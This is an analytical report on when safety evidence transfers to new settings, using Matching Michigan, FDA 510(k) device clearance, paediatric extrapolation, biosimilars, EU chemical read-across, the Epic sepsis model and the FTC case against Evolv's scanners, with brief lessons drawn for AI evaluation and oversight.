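A programme to prevent infections in intensive care began with better evidence. Many intensive-care patients have a central line, a tube into a large vein, which can let bacteria into the blood. The Keystone project in Michigan promoted five precautions, including washing hands, covering the patient with full sterile drapes and removing lines that were no longer needed. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* reports results from 103 intensive-care units. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days with a line in place. The median started lower, at 2.7, and fell to zero, so a minority of units with very high rates must have raised the starting average.

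This study had no comparison group either. But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that a later randomised trial at other hospitals found that the programme reduced infections faster than the background trend.

England repeated the programme in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, calling it Matching Michigan. The first group of adult units started with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 line-days, and by the end the average across all the adult units was 1.48. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a 60% reduction, to almost exactly Michigan's final rate.

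But the units joined in four groups at different times, so those taking part could be compared with those still waiting. Infection rates in the waiting units were falling just as fast. Each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after taking part. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same pace. Infections became much rarer in England, but nobody could show that the programme had caused more than a small part of the change. The comparison may somewhat understate the programme's effect, because the waiting units knew about it and could have started early.

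Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied the programme while it was running. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 members of staff there. In one unit, staff said that the programme had transformed their care. In five it had reinforced work already under way, and in eleven they gave it little credit for anything. (One of the study's authors, Julian Bion, was also the programme's senior clinical lead.)

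The English programme used nearly the same precautions and tools as Michigan's, but organised them differently and introduced them to people with a different history.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | All units together every six months, for up to two days | Two training events for each group, of a day or less |
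| The precautions | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Whoever the unit chose |
| Average infections per 1,000 line-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |

Michigan's units apparently came to see themselves as a community solving a shared problem. English units hardly met after their training, so most assumed that whatever they did was normal. Many staff associated infection control with harsh government targets and suspected officials would use their data against them. Others thought they had already solved the problem, and in one unit somebody had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

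The organisers expected units to be shocked by their own infection rates, and a few were. But some units with high rates dismissed the figures as unreliable, while others took low rates as proof that they needed no improvement, even though they had not always collected the data accurately. Only eight of the 17 participating units understood that staff were meant to use the checklist while inserting a line, and only two always did so. One junior doctor described wearing gloves but no other protective clothing while inserting lines, because the senior doctor on duty insisted on it.

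The unit that did change had tried before and failed. Its staff discovered that their infection rate was far higher than they had believed. A young senior doctor got experienced nurses to watch every insertion, including those by senior doctors, and encouraged them to interrupt if they saw a mistake. The unit reduced its infections to zero. This is only one unit, but it suggests that the programme could still work in England where staff had a serious problem and recognised it.

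Some people saw the difference between the two settings in advance. Leading figures in English intensive care told the organisers that their hospitals were already matching Michigan. When a member of the programme team asked for their infection rates, they didn't know them. Both sides were partly right, since the first group of hospitals had a rate half of Michigan's starting rate but still well above its final one. A national survey of infection rates before the programme would have shown how much room there was to improve, and repeating it after a year would have shown that rates were already falling.

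It is less certain why the programme was received differently in Michigan. Researchers observed the English units as events unfolded, but they worked out only afterwards how Keystone had succeeded, partly from the recollections of the people who ran it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge that Keystone may not have worked the way they describe. Staff opinions about what changed their behaviour are also uncertain evidence, since a doctor may not have realised that the programme led them to wash more carefully.

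It is hard to say whether the improvement lasted. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (Conroy, Mazzella and colleagues, 2025) reports rates between 1.7 and 2.0 per 1,000 line-days in the three years before the Covid pandemic, 3.3 in its first year and 2.2 in 2022–23. But the newer surveillance system uses different criteria for attributing infections to a line, and no more than 38% of units took part in any year.

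### Conditions, implementation and evidence

A safety measure can work less well than expected in a new setting because conditions there are different, because people there did not carry it out as designed, or because it never worked as well as the original evidence suggested. In principle, researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating the measure in its original setting with a proper comparison group and by carrying it out as designed in the new setting.

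| Kind of failure | Repeated in the original setting | Carried out faithfully in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Works as reported | Falls short |
| Implementation | Works as reported | Works as reported |
| Original evidence | Falls short | Falls short |

Ariane 5 failed because the software was moved to new conditions. The software would have kept working on Ariane 4, and the engineers copied it so faithfully that they included a routine Ariane 5 did not need. Switching that routine off at lift-off would have saved the rocket. The *BMJ* debate about the surgical checklist is mainly over whether the problem was how it was implemented or the evidence for it. Ontario's figures can't settle this because nobody independently measured how teams used the checklist. The drop in nudges' effects that DellaVigna and Linos found came mostly from problems with the original evidence.

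Matching Michigan belongs in more than one row. Lower starting rates and earlier government campaigns were conditions that left the programme less to achieve. The missing community of units and the neglected checklists were failures of implementation. Some of Michigan's original improvement may also have been part of a wider trend, since infections of this kind had been falling for years. Conditions and implementation can also be hard to separate. Many staff distrusted the programme because a government agency ran it. This distrust belongs under implementation if the organisers could have asked a professional society to lead instead, as one doctor suggested. But they could not have undone years of resentment over targets, so that part of the distrust is better treated as a condition, like a missing support factor.

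A measure's developers will usually find it easier to blame poor implementation than to accept the other diagnoses, and will recommend more training, which may be the wrong remedy. Suppose a company has staff approve every action an AI agent takes, because the agent made few mistakes in a pilot that used this review, and a harmful action gets through anyway. If the reviewers were approving requests without reading them, training or a lighter workload might help. If they read the request carefully but could not have recognised the harm, because the agent now does more technical work than in the pilot, the company needs different reviewers or tighter limits on the agent. If the pilot had no comparison group and the agent would have made few mistakes without any review, the company doesn't yet know whether review works.

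## How do drug, device and chemical regulators decide that evidence carries over?

Regulators of medical devices, medicines and chemicals often have to decide whether existing evidence is good enough for a new product or a new group of people. Repeating every test would put children and animals through experiments that might produce no new knowledge, so regulators have written rules for accepting evidence from other products or groups. These rules vary widely in how much explanation they require. An American device maker mainly has to show that its product resembles an existing one, whereas a chemical company in Europe has to explain why the resemblance matters.

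### Substantial equivalence

Most medical devices that need review before sale in the US take a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before selling the device and argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the test, which goes roughly as follows:

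1. The maker names a predicate that is legally on the market.
2. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Treating a different disease or group of patients does not always count as a different use.
3. If the two devices also have the same technological characteristics, they are substantially equivalent.
4. If the materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
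5. Where there are such differences, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A maker can usually show that two devices are alike just by comparing their specifications and materials. Larger differences require more evidence, which may include clinical data, but by law the FDA may request only the minimum it needs to decide. A device with a new use, or one that raises different safety questions, normally needs premarket approval, where the maker must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. If the only problem was inadequate data, the maker can apply again with better data.

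A new device can therefore pass by being no worse than its predicate. The FDA's reviewers rely partly on the agency's earlier decision that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review that the FDA requested, found little basis for this reliance. Every chain of predicates begins with devices sold before a 1976 law created the system, and nobody had systematically assessed those devices. Expert panels had considered the risks of each type of device to classify it, but had not assessed the clinical safety of individual products.

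### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In a metal-on-metal hip replacement, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. These implants belonged to the highest-risk class of devices, which Congress meant to go through premarket approval. But the law let them use the 510(k) process until the FDA finished moving them to premarket approval, which it had not done by the end of 2012.

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant cup without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA documents to trace the cup's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 cup components. DePuy named seven predicates in its submission, which Innolitics reproduces in *K080991 · DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc.* (2008), and said the modification was "simply being made to add additional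 cup sizes".

The seven predicates were not independent pieces of evidence. One was DePuy's ASR cup from 2005, and two of the other six had already served as predicates for that cup, according to Innolitics' *K040627 · DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc.* (2005). Some of the seven were individual parts, such as stems and adapter sleeves. A maker could find a predicate for every part of a hip implant without anyone having shown that the parts work well together.

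Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that an unusually large share of ASR XL patients needed another operation. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put that share at about 13% within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010. Patients with five years of follow-up by 2010 must have had their operations by about 2005, so they probably received earlier versions rather than the sizes the FDA cleared in 2008. If so, DePuy was adding sizes to a design that was already failing, which a comparison of specifications could not have shown.

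Laboratory tests had not revealed the problem either. The FDA later ordered the five manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their devices had failed, and they analysed more than 2,000 of them. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that the failed parts had worn more than the tests submitted before clearance predicted. Factors associated with greater wear included a larger head and a cup that took most of its load at the rim. Failed hips may not be typical, but the finding suggests that the tests were gentler than some patients' actual use, and that adding larger sizes was not a trivial change. The agency has since helped to develop harsher tests. In 2016 it required makers of metal-on-metal total hips to stop selling them until they obtained premarket approval, and no such hip now has it.

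Long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 known ancestors and one had 165, with about seven generations in an average chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation fails 10% more often than the one before. After seven generations the failure rate is

1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

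times the original rate, although each device was nearly as good as its predicate. It would be very hard to notice any single step. If 3% of patients with the predicate need another operation, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.3%. A trial comparing the seventh-generation device with the original would need only about 800 in each group. Real devices may improve from one generation to the next, of course. But a regulator who wanted to catch a gradual decline could do so much more cheaply by comparing new devices with a fixed reference than with their immediate predecessors.

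### For and against the route

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that 510(k) could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as a device could pass by being equivalent to any previously cleared device. It reported that 99.5% of submissions with new technological features succeeded between 2005 and 2007. It wanted Congress to replace 510(k) with a better system that would follow devices throughout their lives, once there was enough information to design it. Ardaugh and colleagues add that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

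*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) defends the route as the right one for most devices. About 98% of devices that need review before sale use it, so abolishing it would affect far more than hip implants. A new size of syringe does not obviously need a clinical trial, and a company that had to run one might keep selling a slightly worse syringe instead. The committee's findings also give the defence some support. The committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it thought doctors' continued use of the oldest devices justified some confidence in them.

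However, the committee found that the data collected after devices went on sale were too poor to show how safe the devices were. The absence of a visible crisis is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Registries in Australia and Britain exposed the problems with the ASR XL. The defence is most convincing for simple devices that fail quickly and obviously, and much less so for implants that may take years to fail. Redberg, quoted in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), wants randomised trials for high-risk devices and points out that even premarket approval does not always involve one. The FDA has since drafted further guidance on when a 510(k) submission needs clinical data.

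The great majority of AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the US have also used 510(k). For example, the maker of a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans can name an earlier program with the same purpose as its predicate. The two programs may have the same intended use and similar specifications but have been trained on scans from different hospitals. Independent tests of some hospital AI have found much weaker performance at new sites, and comparing two programs' descriptions would not reveal such a weakness.

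AI software is also easier to change than a hip implant. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a maker's plan for future changes, so the maker does not need a new submission for each one. Under the same law, another company may use only the version from before those changes as a predicate. This prevents one kind of gradual drift, in which a series of planned updates becomes the new standard without review. But once the FDA clears a successor, that successor can itself be used as a predicate.

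### From adults to children

Companies usually test medicines on adults first. Repeating every trial in children would expose them to unnecessary research and delay their access to useful drugs, but adult results may not apply to children. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) gives an international method for deciding how much of the adult evidence applies. It took effect in the EU in January 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration announced its own final version in *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

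A company starts by reviewing three kinds of similarity between adults and children:

- **The disease.** The company compares its causes, symptoms and usual course. Heart failure often has different causes in children, but heart failure due to dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar enough for adult evidence to be useful.
- **The drug's action.** The company compares how adults' and children's bodies absorb, distribute and break down the drug, and how it produces its effects. If a drug acts only on a receptor that babies lack for their first six months, it should not work in younger babies.
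- **The response to treatment.** The company compares how much patients improve at a given exposure to the drug, using evidence from related drugs as well. If doctors measure improvement differently in children, it has to work out how the two measures are related.

E11A treats the answers as matters of degree, whereas earlier approaches often treated diseases as either similar or not. Under E11A, the company lists what it still does not know and plans new studies to fill those gaps. If little uncertainty remains, the company may only need to find a dose that gives children the same blood concentration of the drug as adults, but if a lot remains, it may need a randomised trial in children. Occasionally the existing evidence is good enough that no new data are needed.

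The guideline warns against inferring similarity merely because two confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a drug helps 60% of adults in a large trial and eight of 20 children in a small one. The best estimate for children is only 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, which includes the adult figure mostly because so few children took part. A company could make an overlap even more likely by studying fewer children.

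Regulators generally used to reject extrapolating safety, as opposed to effectiveness, from adults to children. E11A allows it, but companies have to consider harms that could not have appeared in adults. Corticosteroids, for instance, can slow children's growth, which researchers could not discover by studying people who have stopped growing. A company may have to keep collecting safety data for years after approval to find such effects. It should also base the size of its safety study on what is still unknown about the drug's safety in children, rather than choose an arbitrary number.

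The company has to review all the relevant evidence, including unpublished trials, negative results and data from abandoned programmes. This should limit the kind of selective publication that inflated the nudge results. Expert opinion is generally not enough without an assessment of the evidence behind it.

It is too early to know how well E11A works, and it will be hard to find out, because when regulators approve a drug for children without a trial in children, nobody directly learns whether a trial would have confirmed the prediction. Follow-up after approval can reveal unexpected harms, but without a comparison group it may not reveal that a drug works less well in children than in adults.

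### From one disease to another

Regulators may extrapolate from one disease to another when they approve biosimilars. A biosimilar is a near copy of a biological medicine, such as an antibody. Living cells produce these medicines, and another company cannot reproduce them exactly. The maker compares the biosimilar with the original in detail, first in the laboratory and then in people, often with a trial in one disease. Regulators may then approve it for the original's other uses without a trial in each. For this approval, the maker has to consider how the medicine works in each disease, how patients' bodies handle it, and whether their immune reactions or side effects might differ.

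Regulators can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Researchers tested the first biosimilar of the antibody infliximab in rheumatoid arthritis and ankylosing spondylitis, which mainly affects the spine. In 2013 European regulators approved it for those diseases and also for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, which affect the bowel. Canadian regulators at first left out the bowel diseases. Laboratory tests had found that the biosimilar differed from the original in one of the ways the antibody can kill cells, and the Canadian regulators thought this might matter more in the bowel than in the joints. They added the bowel diseases in 2016, and a later randomised trial in Crohn's disease found that the biosimilar worked about as well as the original.

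The Canadian regulators' doubt was reasonable even though the trial did not support it. They specified which mechanism worried them and in which patients, so researchers knew what to test. A vague worry that the bowel might be different would have been much harder to resolve.

### From one chemical to another

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they make or import. Some of the data would normally come from animal tests, but a company using read-across instead predicts a property of one substance, such as whether it harms unborn young, from tests of a similar one. Ball and colleagues (2016) report in *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* that about 75% of the files submitted under REACH used read-across for at least one property.

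The European Chemicals Agency's *Read-Across Assessment Framework* (2017) requires both similar structure and a hypothesis that explains why the similarity permits the prediction and why the differences do not make it unreliable. The company may argue that the body turns both substances into the same compound, which is responsible for any effect, or that different compounds have the same effect because of a feature they share.

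Assessors at the agency (ECHA) judge the argument in four steps:

1. They check that the identity of the target substance is clear and that the company has documented its argument well enough to assess.
2. They choose one of six standard scenarios. The choice depends on whether the company is reasoning from one substance or from a group, which kind of hypothesis it offers and, for groups, whether the strength of the effect varies between members.
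3. They score each element of the argument from 1 to 5. A 5 means that they accept it without reservations and a 3 that they have just enough confidence in it. A 2 means that better explanation or evidence might rescue it, and a 1 means that it has a major flaw which more information probably won't fix.
4. They generally accept the prediction only if every relevant element scores at least 3.

Under ECHA's rule, an argument with nine 5s and one 2 fails, even though its average is 4.7. The rule is close to Cartwright's point that an argument is no stronger than its weakest premise. An AI buyer who adds up points for a vendor's certificates, benchmark scores and references could easily approve a product despite a fatal gap in the argument, and ECHA's rule avoids that mistake.

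One element is bias in choosing the source, since a company with several similar substances could pick the one that looked safest. Assessors therefore consider whether the company has explained how it searched for candidates and why it rejected the others, and whether it used the study that gave most cause for concern. A company can make its prediction more cautious by choosing a source that it expects to be more toxic than the target, provided it can justify that expectation.

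Predicting that a substance is harmless is harder than predicting that it is harmful. ECHA observes that companies typically cannot cite a mechanism when they predict that a substance will have no effect. They may instead be able to show that the substance never reaches the vulnerable part of the body, or does not interact with it in a harmful way. The same asymmetry made comparative process tracing better at showing danger than safety.

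Read-across often fails ECHA's checks. The European Food Safety Authority (2025) lists reasons that include poor documentation, weak hypotheses, low-quality supporting data and too little information about what the substances are. *Read-Across for Toxicological Data Gap Filling* notes that regulators have rejected a significant proportion of submissions, although companies now have extensive guidance. Hartung and Rovida (2025), in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, say that acceptance rises markedly when companies meet the framework's criteria. This is expected because assessors use those criteria to decide, and acceptance does not show that a prediction was correct. After a rejection, ECHA often asks for more data, which may mean new animal tests. Comparing those test results with the rejected predictions could show whether the rules are too strict.

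### How the rules compare

| | US devices (510(k)) | Medicines for children | Biosimilars | EU chemicals (read-across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof | The maker, but the FDA may request only the minimum it needs | The company | The maker | The company, and ECHA will not fill gaps in its argument |
| Must the applicant explain a mechanism? | Not if the use and technology match | Usually, for both the disease and the drug | Yes, for each disease | Yes, for each property |
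| Data from the target | Often none from patients | Anything from none to a randomised trial | A detailed comparison with the original, but not a trial in every disease | Sometimes none, though a smaller study of the target helps |
| After approval | Fewer controls than after premarket approval | Longer-term safety studies where gaps remain | Continued monitoring of side effects | ECHA can check the file and demand tests |

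The applicant formally bears the burden of proof in every column, but what the applicant has to prove matters more. A device maker only has to show a match in use and technology, even if nobody can explain why the predicate was safe, which is close to simple extrapolation. A chemical company that shows a match in structure must also explain why that match supports the prediction. ECHA's rule is probably too demanding for a new size of syringe, while the FDA's was too lenient for the ASR XL. The right amount of explanation seems to depend on how bad a wrong prediction would be and how soon anybody would notice it.

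How much target data a regulator should require also depends on what happens after approval. Requiring little is easier to defend if somebody will monitor the product closely and can withdraw it. The 510(k) route requires less evidence beforehand and less monitoring afterwards than premarket approval does. E11A at least connects the two stages, because a company can use a study after approval to address a gap it could not close before.

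All of these rules also rely on facts about bodies and materials that stay much the same. A cobalt-chrome alloy will have the same properties in next year's hip implants as in this year's. Matching a drug's concentration in the blood is informative because the drug acts on the same receptors in most patients. Chemists have long experience of when similar molecules behave alike.

Developers of AI systems have few regularities of this kind to rely on. A short period of further training can change how a model responds to harmful requests, so two models with nearly identical structures can behave differently. Nobody has an equivalent of blood concentration for drugs, a single measurement that would show when two uses of a model expose people to the same risk. Users may also try to defeat a model's safeguards. The EU's code of practice for AI lets developers rely on a similar model already accepted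 as safe, but the comparison is informative only if they know which similarities matter.

Regulators accept evidence from adults or from other chemicals largely because new tests would burden children or kill animals. Running safety tests on a new AI model usually does neither, so a developer has much less justification for relying on the old model's results. Relying on them is easier to justify when the question is how people will behave after months of using the product, because that study takes as long for AI as for a drug.

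## What have independent tests and enforcement cases shown about vendors' AI products?

Many AI products are sold without any regulator checking whether the seller's evidence applies to the buyer's setting. Hospitals and schools may learn how well a product works for them only after signing the contract. Two such products are unusually well documented in public sources: a hospital sepsis alert that researchers have tested at many sites, and a weapons scanner whose maker settled a case with the US consumer protection agency.

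### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

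Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

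The Michigan researchers tested the model at a new hospital, but they also changed what they measured. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. So part of the drop was probably a failure of construct validity that would have existed even at the hospitals that supplied Epic's data.

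A later Michigan study supports this explanation. When researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model took antibiotics into account, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score by ordering them. A score that partly reflects what doctors already suspect is of little use to a hospital as an early warning.

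Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In statements that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) adds that Epic cited a Colorado study in which the model beat the hospital system's existing warning score.

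The point about thresholds is correct, but it is not an adequate defence of the model. The AUC summarises performance at every threshold, so choosing a different one cannot improve it, and a higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases missed. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, since they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. But the model flagged 6,971 stays in total, or about 38 for each of these patients.

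Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, though these hospitals would seem to need it most.

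*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's sepsis alert on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The alert correctly predicted only 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The researchers think the model performed poorly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than average, differed from those it was built on. This is plausible, but their data don't establish it, because they report how often each group had sepsis and not how well the alert worked for each group.

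### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms and let each hospital fine-tune the model on data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems after each had switched to the new version.

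| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results supported the vendor's figure, and at two of the systems the model exceeded it. The researchers also ran the old version silently on the same patients, where its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, so the improvement can't be due to patients whose outcomes were easier to predict.

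But the threshold did not carry over. Michigan caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 14, while Emory needed 37 to catch the same share. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. A hospital therefore can't set a usable alert from the AUC alone, even if the vendor reports it accurately.

The value of an alert also depends on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the test developed sepsis. With 60% of the cases caught and 17% of the other patients wrongly flagged, the share of alerts that are correct is

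(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 13%

If the alert had performed at MetroHealth, where 1.8% of patients developed sepsis, exactly as it did elsewhere, only about 6% of its alerts would have been correct. The actual share was much higher because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of the patients who did not develop sepsis.

Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one (last row of the table). At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The number of patients excluded at a hospital depends partly on how quickly its laboratory works.

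All four systems fine-tuned the model first, so the results don't show how it would perform at a hospital that skipped this step. They are also large systems with their own researchers, so they may be as unrepresentative as Opower's early customers. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients died. Still, outside tests have broadly confirmed the vendor's accuracy claim for the second version.

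The good results apply only to the new version. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, but more than 100 were still using the original. A hospital manager who reads that researchers have validated "the Epic sepsis model" needs to check which version the hospital has. Local testing need not take long. Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, and a hospital can calculate scores in the background before letting them trigger alerts.

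### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells Express, a scanner that uses electromagnetic fields and AI to look for weapons as people walk through. Its customers include stadiums, theme parks and hospitals, but schools came to make up about half of its business. According to a press release from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, Evolv advertised that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. It also claimed that Express was faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%.

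In November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint alleging that Evolv's claims about its Express scanner were false or unsupported. Express had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had reportedly failed to detect. When school officials then raised its sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. Evolv later offered a more sensitive setting for finding knives, but acknowledged that this setting would still miss some and might require more staff.

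The complaint also concerned a 2021 test of Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at a university in Mississippi, ran the test, and Evolv promoted the resulting report as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test, had worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report and had sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. The 25-page version that Evolv released made Express look fairly good. A 52-page version, which became public by mistake, showed that Express had detected most guns but only 58% of knives.

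A stadium is also an easier place for such a scanner than a school, because fewer people there carry laptops and ring binders. Two sets of figures suggest how much this could matter, though both come from sources with a position on the company. The digital rights group EFF, a critic of Evolv, reports that a trial in the New York subway found 12 knives and produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.3%. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, reports that scanners in Dorchester County, Maryland, flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, of which 123 were weapons, a false-alarm rate of about 23%. A fund affiliated with its publisher held Evolv shares.

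If 1,000 people arrive in a morning, staff would handle about 43 false alarms at the subway's rate and 230 at Dorchester County's. The two operators may have chosen different sensitivity settings, so the contents of school bags may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, labour costs depend on the number of false alarms, so a saving measured at one kind of site could easily vanish at another. Neither set of figures includes weapons that the scanners missed.

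Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no money. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results without sound evidence. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more after using the first ones for over 45 days. The order gives no reason for these exclusions, but the first and third cover schools that had some chance to judge the scanners on site before committing further.

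Evolv (2024) said in its statement on the settlement that it disagreed with the allegations and that the case concerned "past marketing language". It stressed that the FTC had not challenged the scanner's core efficacy, that the right to cancel affected only about 4% of its installed units, and that it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. The commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case, although Commissioner Holyoak objected to the cancellation right.

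Evolv's point about efficacy is partly fair, because a scanner can be worth having even if its maker exaggerates. But the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, which is hard to separate from whether the scanner works.

Many schools kept their scanners. Cera and Koppelman quote a security director in Madera, California, who, before relying on the scanners, had law enforcement officers carry a wide range of weapons through them. His test is good evidence for Madera, at the settings he used. Cera and Koppelman also report that in Prince William County, the number of weapons other than guns fell by 72% in the first year with Express. This drop is harder to interpret because, if schools count mainly the weapons they find, the count will fall both when students leave knives at home and when scanners miss them.

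### What an advertiser has to be able to prove

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long interpreted this to mean that advertisers need a reasonable basis, which lawyers call substantiation, for a factual claim before they make it. An unsupported claim can break the law even if it later turns out to be true. How much evidence is reasonable depends on, among other things, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement claims a level of proof, with words such as "proven" or "tests show", the advertiser must have at least that level of evidence.

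The order against Evolv sets a more detailed standard for one company. Qualified people must have produced the evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so Evolv can't rely on a favourable report and ignore a less favourable one. The standard also covers claims that the company implies, including through an endorsement or a product's name.

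When a product was tested in a different setting from the one it is sold for, the important claims are the implied ones. If an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Suppose a company tells school principals that "independent tests prove our scanner detects weapons". The principals will take this to be about schools. If the only tests were in a stadium, they support that claim only if the company has a reason, one that security experts would accept, to think the results also hold in schools, where everyone carries a bag full of metal and electronics.

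The company could instead say that its scanner detected 58% of knives in a test at one stadium in 2021. That claim would sell fewer scanners, but it needs no evidence about schools as long as the rest of the advertisement doesn't suggest that schools can expect the same result. Epic could similarly have described its original figure as the AUC for predicting billed sepsis at the hospitals that supplied the data. A hospital would then have been more likely to notice that it wanted to predict something else.

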